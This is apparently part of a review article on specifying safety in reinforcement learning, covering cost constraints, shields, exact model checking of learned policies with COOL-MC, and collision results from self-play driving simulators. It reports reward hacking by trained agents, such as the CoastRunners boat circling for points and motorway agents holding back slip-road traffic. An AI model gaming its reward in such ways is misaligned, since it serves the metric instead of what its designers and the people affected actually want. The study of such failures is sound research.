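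Specifying a known hazard correctly is difficult too. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a cost function that is too loose may fail to keep the agent safe, while one that is too strict can ruin its performance. Zhao and colleagues report that when standard methods kept violating a limit of zero, He and colleagues blamed the cost function. Their program AutoCost searched automatically for better cost functions, and agents trained with the results stopped violating the limit once learning had converged. So in those tasks, even a designer who had foreseen the hazard and set the right limit could have ended up with an unsafe agent.

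The objection is right about unforeseen hazards, then, but constraints still help with a hazard that the designer foresaw but penalised too lightly, and with a limit that no single reward can express. They are also easier for other people to check. An inspector can judge a limit of "at most 0.002 collisions per trip" without knowing the fares, but would have to work out what the taxi gains by taking risks in order to judge a penalty of 500. Koenighofer and colleagues make a similar point when they stress that a shield's specification is independent of the agent's learning objective.

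Some constraints also cover hazards that nobody listed. A rule to keep a minimum distance from every detected object protects cyclists without mentioning them. García and Fernández describe a constraint by Moldovan and Abbeel under which the agent may visit only states from which it can return to the start with at least a chosen probability. For a taxi, this would rule out flooded underpasses and anything else that might leave it stranded. It wouldn't protect pedestrians, because the taxi could still return to the start after hitting one.

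A human teacher is the most flexible protection against surprises, since a person can recognise dangers that nobody specified. García and Fernández distinguish between agents that request help when they detect a need for it and teachers who step in unasked. An agent that doesn't detect a danger won't request help, so only a teacher who steps in unasked is much use against such dangers. That teacher has to watch the taxi all the time.

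## Exact checks of learned policies

Constraints and shields influence a policy while it learns, but a designer can also check the policy after training. With a model of the taxi's world, the designer can compute how often the trained taxi breaks a requirement, whatever reward it was trained on. Dennis Gross and his co-authors have done this for a taxi and several other small tasks.

### How COOL-MC works

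COOL-MC, a tool Gross and colleagues published in 2022, takes as input a model of the environment, a trained policy and a property such as P(eventually collision). The model is an MDP written in PRISM, a language in which each command gives a condition, an action and the probabilities of what happens next. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, follows only the action the policy chooses there, and adds every state to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each added state until no new states appear.

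The result is a Markov chain, a model in which every state has fixed probabilities for the next state and no choices are left. COOL-MC passes the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability that the property holds. The calculation covers every possible trip, and its result is exact apart from a small numerical error. A simulation would estimate the probability from a sample of trips and could easily miss a collision that happens once in 100,000 trips. The neural network can have any size or structure, because COOL-MC uses only the action the network picks.

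*Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Platelet Inventory Management* (Gross, 2026) gives a four-state example that is small enough to solve by hand. Two of the states are labelled "goal" and "empty", so the example can stand for a taxi that either delivers its passenger or runs out of fuel. At the start, the taxi has two actions. The first leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and to a side street with probability 0.7. The second leads to the side street with probability 0.4 and to an empty tank with probability 0.6. In the side street, the taxi has only one action, which leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to an empty tank with probability 0.2.

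Suppose the trained policy picks the first action. The second one then drops out of the chain. Let $x_0$ be the probability of running out of fuel from the start and $x_1$ the same probability from the side street. Then

$$x_1 = 0.2, \qquad x_0 = 0.7\,x_1 = 0.14.$$

A policy that picks the second action runs out of fuel with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Most real chains contain loops, which turn this into a set of simultaneous equations. Suppose the side street leads back to the start with probability 0.5, to the goal with probability 0.4 and to an empty tank with probability 0.1. With the first action, the equations become

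$$x_1 = 0.5\,x_0 + 0.1, \qquad x_0 = 0.7\,x_1,$$

and the solution is $x_0 \approx 0.108$. For a larger chain, Storm solves the same kind of system with thousands or millions of unknowns.

Some learned policies choose between actions at random. The 2022 version of COOL-MC treated such a policy as if it always took its most likely action. In March 2024, Gross and Spieker weighted each action by its probability. In the original four-state example, a taxi that takes the first action 90% of the time and the second 10% runs out of fuel with probability 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.194. The older method would give 0.14.

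In Crazy Climber, for example, a simplified Atari game in which a climber has to dodge falling objects, the older method gave a collision probability of 0 and the newer one gave 1. The property had no time limit, so presumably even a small chance of a wrong move at each step eventually led to a collision. Policies trained with the entropy bonus that Massiani and colleagues studied have the same weakness, because they give every action some probability.

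### The taxi that never ran out of fuel

The taxi of Gross and colleagues works on a five-by-five grid with a petrol station. Its tank holds 10 units of fuel, and an episode consists of two jobs. At each step it pays the following penalty, and training tries to make the total as small as possible:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it drops off its passenger} \\ 21 & \text{if it picks up a passenger} \\ 21 + \text{distance to the destination} & \text{otherwise, with a passenger on board} \\ 21 + \text{distance to the passenger} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

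The distance is the number of squares east or west plus the number north or south. The formula has no fuel term.

The full model has 8,576 states. One policy, a neural network trained for 60,000 episodes, visits 252 of them. For this policy, Storm computed a probability of 0 that the taxi runs out of fuel and a probability of 1 that it finishes both jobs. The taxi therefore met a safety requirement that is not part of its reward function.

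One reason is that the taxi needs fuel to do its work. Gross (2026) explains that one job from the starting position uses a full tank and that two jobs require at least two refuellings. If an empty taxi can't continue, a taxi that is certain to finish both jobs can't run out of fuel on the way, so the second result implies the first.

Every number in the formula is a penalty or zero, so the taxi could keep its total penalty low by ending the episode early as well as by finishing the jobs. Whether the reward discourages running out of fuel therefore depends on what happens when the tank is empty, and the published descriptions differ on this. In 2022, Gross and colleagues wrote that the episode ends once the taxi has done its jobs, but did not say what happens if the fuel runs out. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement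 Learning Policies*, give the same formula but add that the episode also ends when the taxi runs out of fuel. Gross also describes it this way in 2026.

If an empty tank ends the episode with no extra penalty, the formula favours running out of fuel. The distance on this grid is at most 8, so the penalty per step is at most 29, and a taxi that drives around until its 10 units of fuel are gone accumulates a penalty of at most about 290. The taxi that Gross and Spieker trained in 2025 averaged 615, yet it finished both jobs with probability 1. Either the environment adds a penalty for an empty tank that the formula leaves out, or the training missed a policy that had a lower penalty but was much worse in practice. The two-route taxi had a similar problem on a 30-step trip, where it scored better by crashing at step 3.

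If a stranded taxi keeps receiving penalties instead, running out of fuel leads to a very large total, because each remaining step adds at least 21 and the taxi never delivers anyone. The training figures from 2022 fit this version better. The taxi acted at random at the start of training, so it would soon have used up its fuel. If that had ended the episode without further penalty, the early episodes would probably have totalled a few hundred each. But the lowest average penalty over 100 episodes during training was about 1,220 for the policy that Storm checked and about 1,473 for a second one. The ordinary step penalties therefore probably discouraged running out of fuel in 2022, as long as a stranded taxi kept receiving them.

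How well a taxi manages its fuel is little evidence of whether it avoids collisions. A taxi with an empty tank can't earn, so a reward for deliveries can discourage running out of fuel even if it wasn't designed to. But a taxi that hits someone may still collect its fare.

### Collisions under a reward that counts them

In the Avoidance environment, by contrast, the reward depends only on avoiding collisions. An agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles and earns 100 for every step without a collision. A collision earns 0 and ends the episode, so the agent also loses everything it could have earned in later steps.

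The trained policies still collide. In March 2024, Gross and Spieker used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, to train a policy that collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84. Its average return during training was 6,194, or about 62 safe steps per episode, which doesn't show how rarely it gets through 100 steps. In September 2024, they used deep Q-learning, another standard algorithm, to train a policy that avoids collisions with probability 0.68. That probability fell to 0.25 when they cut the network's connections from the input for the agent's horizontal position. The two studies may have used different settings, such as the probability that the agent fails to move, so they don't show which algorithm is safer.

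It is also unclear how much of this is a failure of learning, because two obstacles might trap even a perfect agent. The March paper gives a comparison figure of 1.0 for the environment without any trained policy, but this is an upper bound, the collision probability under the worst possible behaviour. Neither paper reports the lowest collision probability that any policy can achieve, which would settle the question. Computing this minimum would probably have been easy, since building and checking the whole model of 15,625 states took only two seconds.

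Two other environments show how much the best attainable value matters:

- *Frozen Lake.* An agent crosses slippery ice and earns 1 if it reaches a frisbee. The policy that Gross and colleagues trained in 2022 falls into the water with probability 0.18, which looks poor. But Gross computed in 2026 that no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822. If the two lakes are the same, the trained policy is about as good as an agent that tries to cross can be.
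- *Freeway.* A chicken crosses a busy road and earns 1 if it reaches the other side, and the episode ends if a car hits it. The policy from March 2024 gets across with probability 0.7. The upper bound for any policy is 1, and the policy from September 2024 reaches 0.99, so if the settings were the same, the first policy could have done far better.

The Freeway reward matches exactly what the designer wants, which is a chicken that crosses without being hit. The shortfall in March 2024 therefore probably came from the learning process, and better training looks more promising than adding another term to the reward.

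### Finishing the jobs without a fuel reserve

A taxi that never runs out of fuel may still break a stricter requirement, such as the one described earlier, to keep a reserve of at least 4 units whenever a passenger is on board. Gross checks this requirement on six taxi networks that were made only to finish two jobs. All six finish both jobs with probability 1. Four also keep the fuel reserve with probability 1, while the other two keep it with probability 0.

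The first job probably explains why the probability is exactly 0. According to the 2025 description of the taxi, the first passenger always has the same starting point and destination, so a taxi that lets its fuel run low during that job will do so in every episode.

Two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three of these six networks. They received the PRISM model, the property, a short description of the environment and the shape of the network, and wrote out all the weights as numbers. Because none of the networks learned from a reward, the result isn't evidence about what reward training does. It does show that a policy can do its task perfectly yet always break a safety requirement that nobody included in the specification.

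The task and the requirement don't conflict here, because a policy can satisfy both with probability 1. When Gross gave the language models the fuel requirement as the target, all six runs ended with a network that meets it. He ran each combination of model and task only three times, so the four-to-two split is a rough indication at best.

In one of those later runs, the first version of the network met the fuel requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then corrected many of the wrong choices, which raised the share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The share is misleading because it includes states that the taxi never visits, where even thousands of mistakes can be harmless, whereas a single mistake on the taxi's usual route is enough to violate the requirement. Storm found the problem,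 and the language model repaired the network on the next attempt.

### Platelet orders and sepsis treatment

Gross has also applied COOL-MC to two medical problems in which the reward does include the main hazard. In one, a blood bank must decide how many platelets to order. Platelets keep for only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them and ordering too few leaves patients without. The reward includes a penalty of 5 for each unit of demand the bank can't meet and 1 for each unit that expires.

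The policy trained on this penalty runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 2.9%. This covers 100 days, since the model uses one step for each day's order and one for its demand. In about half of these cases, the stock goes from at least 5 units to nothing without first passing through a lower level that could have warned the staff. The best possible policy runs out with probability about $3.14 \times 10^{-10}$.

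Either the shortage penalty is too small for anyone who wants the risk close to zero, or the policy was poorly trained. The figure of three in ten billion can't be used to tell which, because it comes from optimising the probability of a stockout instead of the 5:1 penalty.

The second study, *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), uses a model built from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and it earns a reward of 1 if the patient survives. The trained policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this model, where the lowest possible is 0.633.

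This is weak evidence that a simple survival reward leads to safe treatment, because the network first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result mainly shows that a neural network can reproduce an optimal policy that has already been computed.

Gross also examined which of the 47 patient measurements the network relies on. In 93.4% of the states, the most important one is the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. He suspects that the network may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Within the model, this doesn't reduce the survival probability, which is already the best possible, but it could fail with patients whom the model doesn't represent well.

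### What an exact check requires

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step methods. A step-wise method examines one decision at a time. For instance, it can check whether any sensor reading that a robot might receive with an obstacle straight ahead makes the network choose to drive forward. This needs no model of the environment, and the survey describes these tools as the most mature. However, small errors can add up over many steps, so a policy that passes every such check may still lead to a collision. Even for a single step, the time needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

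Multi-step methods such as COOL-MC follow the policy and its environment over time, so they can check properties such as whether the taxi ever collides. They require a model of how the environment behaves, or at least a cautious approximation, and an exact answer is only as accurate as this model. The sepsis model, for example, reflects how hospitals treated patients between 2001 and 2012, and treatment has changed since then.

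The number of states also limits exact checking. On a ten-by-ten Avoidance grid, the agent and its two obstacles can be arranged in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways. Storm ran out of memory on the full model, which has more than 118 million transitions. With a trained policy, the chain had about 29 million transitions, and COOL-MC needed about 52 minutes to build it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. COOL-MC could also handle an eleven-by-eleven grid but not a twelve-by-twelve one. A third obstacle on the ten-by-ten grid would multiply the number of arrangements by 100.

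COOL-MC also requires separate, countable states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. A real car moves continuously among dozens of other road users. Other methods can handle continuous movement by computing a region that contains every position the car could reach. Marzari and colleagues note that these regions overestimate what is reachable by more as the time horizon grows. After enough steps, such a method may therefore be unable to rule out a collision even if the car would never have one.

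Finally, as with constraints and shields, someone has to know what to check for, and a property can cover less than it seems to. Gross's original six taxi networks all passed the check for two jobs, but when he gave them a third, four finished it with probability 1 and two with probability 0.

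## Simulator experiments with and without safety terms

Researchers can check a reward function exactly only in small environments. To see how one performs in traffic, they train an agent in a simulator and count its collisions. The count is only an estimate, but the simulation can cover a whole city.

### Demonstrations from 2016 to 2022

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The score had no safety term, so hitting another boat did not affect it.

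Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built this kind of omission into a set of test worlds, *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent receives a reward, and the experimenters also score it on a measure it never sees. In one grid, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer path leaves the box movable. The reward depends only on the number of steps and whether the agent reaches the goal. Two standard learning algorithms took the shorter path, earning a high reward but a poor score on the hidden measure.

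*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, where simulated robots move among hazards and a cost signal records each unsafe step. Algorithms that ignored this signal earned high returns but took many unsafe steps. Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms kept unsafe steps close to a set limit but earned lower returns. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method designed to respect such limits, often exceeded them.

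Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied how capable the agent was. In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Agents with larger networks learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that the motorway traffic kept moving fast. They earned more reward than agents with smaller networks, but journeys took longer. In an insulin-dosing task, more capable agents also did better on the reward and worse on the real objective.

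A larger network or longer training should help a taxi that has learned badly, but can make matters worse if the reward leaves something out.

### A left turn with different collision penalties

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* compares the two main remedies, a collision penalty and a restriction to safe actions. A car has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding a pedestrian, another car or both. It can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate, and it earns a reward of 1 for completing the turn. The researchers varied the collision penalty between 1 and 5 and the penalty for each action between 0 and 0.05.

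For the restricted version, they first computed the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision after each possible action. The car could then choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. If no action met this threshold, it took the safest one. The table gives the collision rate and the average number of time steps over 10,000 simulated runs. A third car follows hand-written rules.

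| Other road users | Collision penalty only | Restricted to safe actions | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63%, 22.7 steps | 0%, 17.2 steps | 0.05%, 41.8 steps |
| One car | 0.20%, 14.8 steps | 0%, 22.4 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps |
| Both | 0.96%, 22.2 steps | 0%, 28.5 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |

The collisions in the first column seem to have different causes. With one pedestrian, the restricted car is both safer and faster. Without discounting, it would therefore earn more than the unrestricted car under any of the rewards tested, which means the unrestricted car failed to learn the best policy for its own reward.

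With one other car, the unrestricted policy collides in 0.2% of runs but saves 7.6 steps. If each action reduces the reward by 0.01, saving those steps adds about 0.08, and the collision penalty would have to be about 37 to outweigh that. The largest collision penalty in the experiment was 5, which was probably too small unless the deduction for each action was close to zero.

Raising the penalty to 5 made the car stay where it was. The arithmetic differs from that of the taxi that parks because its penalty is too large. With a reward of 1 for arriving and −5 for a collision, and ignoring action costs and discounting, trying to cross is better than waiting forever unless more than one attempt in six ends in a collision. The trained cars collided in fewer than one run in 100. A car early in training may well collide more often than one time in six, so the car probably learned to stay put before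 it learned to cross. A penalty can therefore be too large for the learning process even when the best policy under it would be fine.

Across the settings tested, the restricted car reached combinations of safety and speed that no choice of penalty produced. It also had no collisions during training in the scenario with both road users. Even a car that chose at random among the permitted actions never collided, so the safety came from the restriction. Learning only reduced the number of steps, which was about 76 to 87 for the random car.

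Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is limited evidence that the policy meets the specification, because a policy with a collision probability of 0.0003, three times the allowed limit, would have about a 5% chance of the same result. The claim that the policy avoids collisions with probability 0.9999 therefore rests on the calculation, which used a model of how the simulated pedestrian and driver behave. For the scenario with both a pedestrian and a driver, the researchers computed the safe actions for each separately and permitted only actions safe for both, so the calculation did not cover the two together.

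### A safe option that some agents fail to use

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, provides tasks that remain a common test for constrained methods. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) compares its method with two earlier ones, RCRL and RESPO, which use Lagrange multipliers to balance performance against safety.

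The first test is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the middle of one side and must reach the middle of the opposite side. Three unsafe cells block the direct route, so the shortest safe route takes eight moves. At each step the agent chooses a direction and one of two modes. In Normal mode it moves as intended 70% of the time and may slip into an unsafe cell. In Shield mode it moves as intended only 60% of the time, but if a move would take it into an unsafe cell, it stays where it is.

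The second test simplifies CarGoal, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives to a goal past a row of eight hazards. Lin and colleagues reduced the task to 169 safe states and one unsafe state. Shield again blocks dangerous moves.

Their method separates safety from performance. The safety part measures how quickly the chance of remaining safe shrinks as time goes on:

$$\lambda = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\log \Pr(\text{still safe after } n \text{ steps}).$$

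If the agent has a 1% risk of entering an unsafe state at every step, $\lambda = \log 0.99$, or about −0.01, and it has a 55% chance of staying safe for 60 steps. The highest possible $\lambda$ is 0, for an agent that never becomes unsafe. The safety controller chooses the mode that makes $\lambda$ as high as possible, assuming the other controller picks the worst direction. The other controller then looks for the route with the lowest total penalty in a version of the world where moves with good prospects of long-term safety are more likely.

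Lin and colleagues trained each method with 100 random seeds and tested the results over at most 60 decisions. Their method never entered an unsafe state in either world and had a substantial probability of reaching the goal. They describe the violation probabilities of RCRL and RESPO as high, and both reached the goal less often.

All three methods could choose Shield, and an agent that always chose it would be perfectly safe, so the requirement was achievable. The two older methods failed either because they had not learned enough or because of how they weigh safety against performance, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't isolate the treatment of safety, because the older methods maximise discounted totals while the new one minimises an average cost.

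The result of zero is also weaker evidence that the new method can find safe behaviour than it appears. Once the method has learned to choose Shield everywhere, the special weighting of probabilities disappears and it only has to learn an ordinary shortest route. A real car has no mode that rules out every collision. Lin and colleagues also did not test an agent trained on the task cost alone, so the comparison can't show how much harm leaving safety out causes. If a run stopped at an unsafe cell, such an agent would do best to head straight for one, like the taxi that crashed at step 3 to avoid the cost of a long trip.

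### Self-play driving with a collision term

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of rewards. The team at Apple trained a driving policy by self-play, in which copies of the same neural network control all the road users and learn from each other's behaviour. They used no human driving data. The reward is an ordinary weighted sum that includes a term for collisions.

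The Gigaflow simulator puts up to 150 road users on a map. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The simulator draws random reward weights for each road user and gives them to the network as input. The same network therefore learns to drive cautiously when its collision penalty is high and recklessly when it is low. The table lists the main reward terms, where $v$ is speed in metres per second. The last column gives the settings for a long test of safe driving.

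| Event | Reward in training | Setting in the safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 | +1 |
| Collision with a vehicle or pedestrian | −(α + 0.1$v$), with α between 0 and 3 | α = 3 |
| Leaving the road | between −3 and 0 | −3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | between −1 and 0 | −1 |
| Driving along the lane at over 2.5 m/s | up to +0.0025 per second | the same |

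Smaller terms discourage harsh acceleration and reversing and encourage the car to stay in the middle of its lane.

In the safety test, the cars drove on average more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before one hit something or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite figures for human drivers in the United States of about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco. The simulated cars faced easier conditions, because every other driver was a copy of the same policy with the same cautious settings. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and made each car perceive vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side.

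The reward would permit a lot of risk. The discount factor is 0.999 for each step of 0.3 seconds, so reaching a nearby waypoint one second later reduces a car's reward by about 0.0033. A collision at 10 m/s subtracts 4 at the most cautious setting. On these two figures alone, saving a second would increase the expected reward as long as the added risk of collision was below about one in 1,200. If the car took a risk of that size once an hour, it would crash after about 50 days of driving on average. It lasted 17.5 years, so it must almost never have faced that choice. Apparently, a skilled driver in this simulated traffic can avoid nearly every collision while losing almost no time, so even a modest penalty is enough to prevent most collisions.

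The amount of training also made a large difference. In a test where several lanes merge into one, agents still left their lanes and crashed after 100 million steps of experience. After a billion steps they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion every car got through reliably. The researchers used the same reward throughout. With collisions in the reward, more training made the cars safer, whereas more capable agents in the slip-road experiment did more damage.

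Scale also helps with the rarity of collisions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw as the main obstacle to learning from a penalty. Even at one incident every 3 million km, 1.6 billion km of driving would contain over 500. Gigaflow also discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected, so rare dangerous moments make up more of the training data. Some simulated drivers occasionally brake for no reason or fail to see other cars, which gives the rest more emergencies to learn from.

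The researchers found that, because of discounting, an agent may run a red light if the wait is long enough. They dealt with this weakness in the reward by changing the simulation, limiting red lights in training to ten seconds. For a car with a waypoint just beyond the light, discounting reduces the waypoint's value by about 0.03 over a ten-second wait and about 0.33 over a two-minute wait. The penalties for running a red light are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if crossing were otherwise safe, about 3% of cars would gain by running the shorter light and about a third by running the longer one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their agents still stop at much longer red lights in later tests. They do so out of a habit from training, which the reward alone would not always justify.

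### Collisions on independent tests

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, where other software controls the traffic. It beat the best earlier result on each.

On nuPlan, which recreates recorded traffic situations, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. The researchers attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles that ran red lights. On Waymax, which uses recordings from Waymo's cars, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or about 0.4%. They judge that it was at fault and could have avoided the collision in only five of the 187.

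These are the researchers' own judgements of fault, though they published videos of the incidents. Without such a review, the raw rate on Waymax would be misleading, because even the recorded human drivers have a collision rate of 0.61% there. Each Waymax scenario lasts eight seconds, so the 44,097 scenarios add up to about 98 hours. Five avoidable collisions in that time are about one every 20 hours, compared with one incident in 17.5 years among cautious copies of the policy. Part of the gap may come from busier scenes, and the researchers also cite perception problems and odd behaviour by the simulated traffic. But the comparison suggests that the result of the long test depends as much on the other drivers as on the policy.

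Benchmarks can also leave out safety terms. The nuPlan score does not include red-light violations and strongly rewards progress, so a car can improve its score by running a red light. The CARLA benchmark penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler reward in *CaRL*, based on the share of its route that the car completes. A violation either ends the drive or reduces what the car earns from then on by a multiplying factor. Ending the drive takes away the reward for the rest of the route, much as the two-route taxi loses its fare when a crash ends the trip. They trained on 300 million samples of experience in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan. When they increased the amount of data in each learning step, the simple reward continued to work, but a popular, more complicated reward that adds up separate terms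 for progress, position and direction stopped working well.

CaRL scored 64 out of 100 on a hard set of long CARLA routes, far ahead of other reinforcement learning methods with more complex rewards. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, it scored 90.6, compared with 93.8 for the Gigaflow policy. These scores combine progress with collisions and other violations, so they are not collision rates, but they do show that a designer can include safety without a long list of carefully tuned terms.

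Other self-play systems are much less safe. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) crash about once every 30 minutes, which the paper describes as well below human ability. The Avoidance agents that Gross and Spieker checked also collided often, even though their reward depended only on collisions, so a collision term is not sufficient by itself.

### An attempt to repeat the result in Tartu

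Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. They trained on a map with 436 km of lanes. Their reward, which resembles Gigaflow's, gives 0.25 for each waypoint and subtracts a collision penalty of $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $C$ varies between 0 and 1 from car to car.

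Because the penalty varies, the training data show how it affects collisions. Cars with $C$ below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of all pairs of cars would include one. Pairs in which both cars had a penalty this low made up 1% of pairs but 8% of collisions. The comparison is imperfect because a collision ended the drive for cars with $C$ of at least 0.5, while the others drove on and could collide again. Still, one would expect this pattern if some penalties are too small.

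Below a penalty weight of 0.25, cars left the road more often as the weight fell, but above 0.25 the weight made no visible difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that cars gain little from hitting the edge of the road, so a small penalty is enough. When one car had a very low penalty, a high penalty for the other did little to prevent collisions between them, because a careful driver can't prevent every crash that a reckless one causes.

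On the three sets of CARLA routes, their better-driving network scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, compared with 92 to 99 for Gigaflow. The difference in reward design can't explain the whole gap, because their network is about a tenth of the size and learned from 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. The two systems had broadly similar results for collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, but the smaller one did much worse on traffic rules, and some of those failures can be traced to the reward.

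The researchers left stop signs out of the reward because the Tartu map does not distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common there. On CARLA, the car often failed to stop at them. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 of these violations. In 62%, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. The collision penalty thus produced most, but not all, of the caution that stop signs are meant to ensure.

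**Red lights.** The reward does penalise the car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven round the line in the oncoming lane, which is more dangerous than simply running the light. Nearly all the rest came from a mismatch between the two simulators, since CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. A larger penalty would not stop the car from driving round the line and might encourage it. The researchers propose penalising the car for driving through the junction while the light is red, whichever lane it uses.

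The car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car drove in front of them in 15% of scenes, drove behind them in 71%, and stopped in 14%. This is another case of a missing term, because the reward contains nothing about giving way to pedestrians. Driving behind a pedestrian may avoid a collision, but it is unlikely to be what the pedestrian would want.

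Some of these terms are hard to write. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general procedure for deciding whether a car gave way at a line. If they had one, they could penalise a car for failing to give way. The obstacle is therefore recognising the behaviour, which is a separate problem from those in the theorems about what a single number can express. They suggest learning such behaviour from recordings of human drivers instead.

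### From the simulator to the road

One of the Tartu tests shows that cars can have a good collision record and still get the right of way wrong. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, even though the give-way line was on the side road. When the researchers hid these lines from the cars, the cars behaved differently in only one scene.

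Two copies of a policy that learned together can develop their own convention for who goes first, but a human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025), which presents a method for keeping self-play closer to human driving, raises the general concern that policies which maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. Simulators that contain only copies of the policy can't measure that risk. Waymax and nuPlan measure it only partly, because most of their traffic follows simple programmed rules.

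The simulated cars also get information that real cars would lack. The Tartu policy receives the exact position and speed of nearby objects, even those a wall would hide from a real car. Gigaflow adds some noise and limits how many other road users a car can observe, but it largely leaves out the cameras and software that would have to detect them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about such policies in the physical world before solving the transfer from simulation. Neither a collision penalty nor a shield can protect a pedestrian whom the software fails to detect.

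The variety of the simulated world also matters. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, criticises Gigaflow for training only on synthetic maps and with road users that all follow the same kind of dynamics. The criticism is only partly justified, because Gigaflow varies the road users' size, acceleration and steering, and its policy coped with real maps on two benchmarks. But the tests can cover only situations that somebody recorded or programmed.

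Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that once collision rates were very low, rare simulator bugs caused most of the remaining incidents, including gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes that made a car appear to have left the road. The researchers watched videos of the incidents and fixed the bugs one by one. Such a review can reveal false collisions, but not collisions that the simulator missed, because those produce no incident to watch.

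Gigaflow detects collisions but does not simulate what happens in them. The penalty depends on the car's own speed, so hitting a pedestrian receives the same penalty as hitting a parked lorry at the same speed. A count of incidents per kilometre doesn't distinguish between these collisions either, so two policies with equal counts could injure very different numbers of people.

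## Audits of reward functions written for self-driving cars

Researchers can also work out which behaviour a reward function favours without training anything. The main study of this kind is *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues at Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin. They examined rewards written by experts, most of whom had tried to include safety, so the study is better evidence of how real rewards go wrong than a toy example.

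### Nineteen papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. These included every such paper they could find in the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues on automated driving. They picked ten for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for missing details. The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020. All are research papers, so the audit doesn't cover the rewards that companies use in cars on the road.

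Knox and colleagues applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning sign.

| Fault or warning sign | Result |
|---|---|
| The reward encourages habits as well as results, with no guarantee that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly reward habits and 2 more arguably do; none of the 8 studied closely gives a guarantee |
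| The reward ranks a clearly worse drive above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| The reward tolerates more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Trained cars exploit a loophole | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| An important outcome is missing | No count |
| Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| The designer tuned the reward by trial and error | All 8 research teams that described their process |
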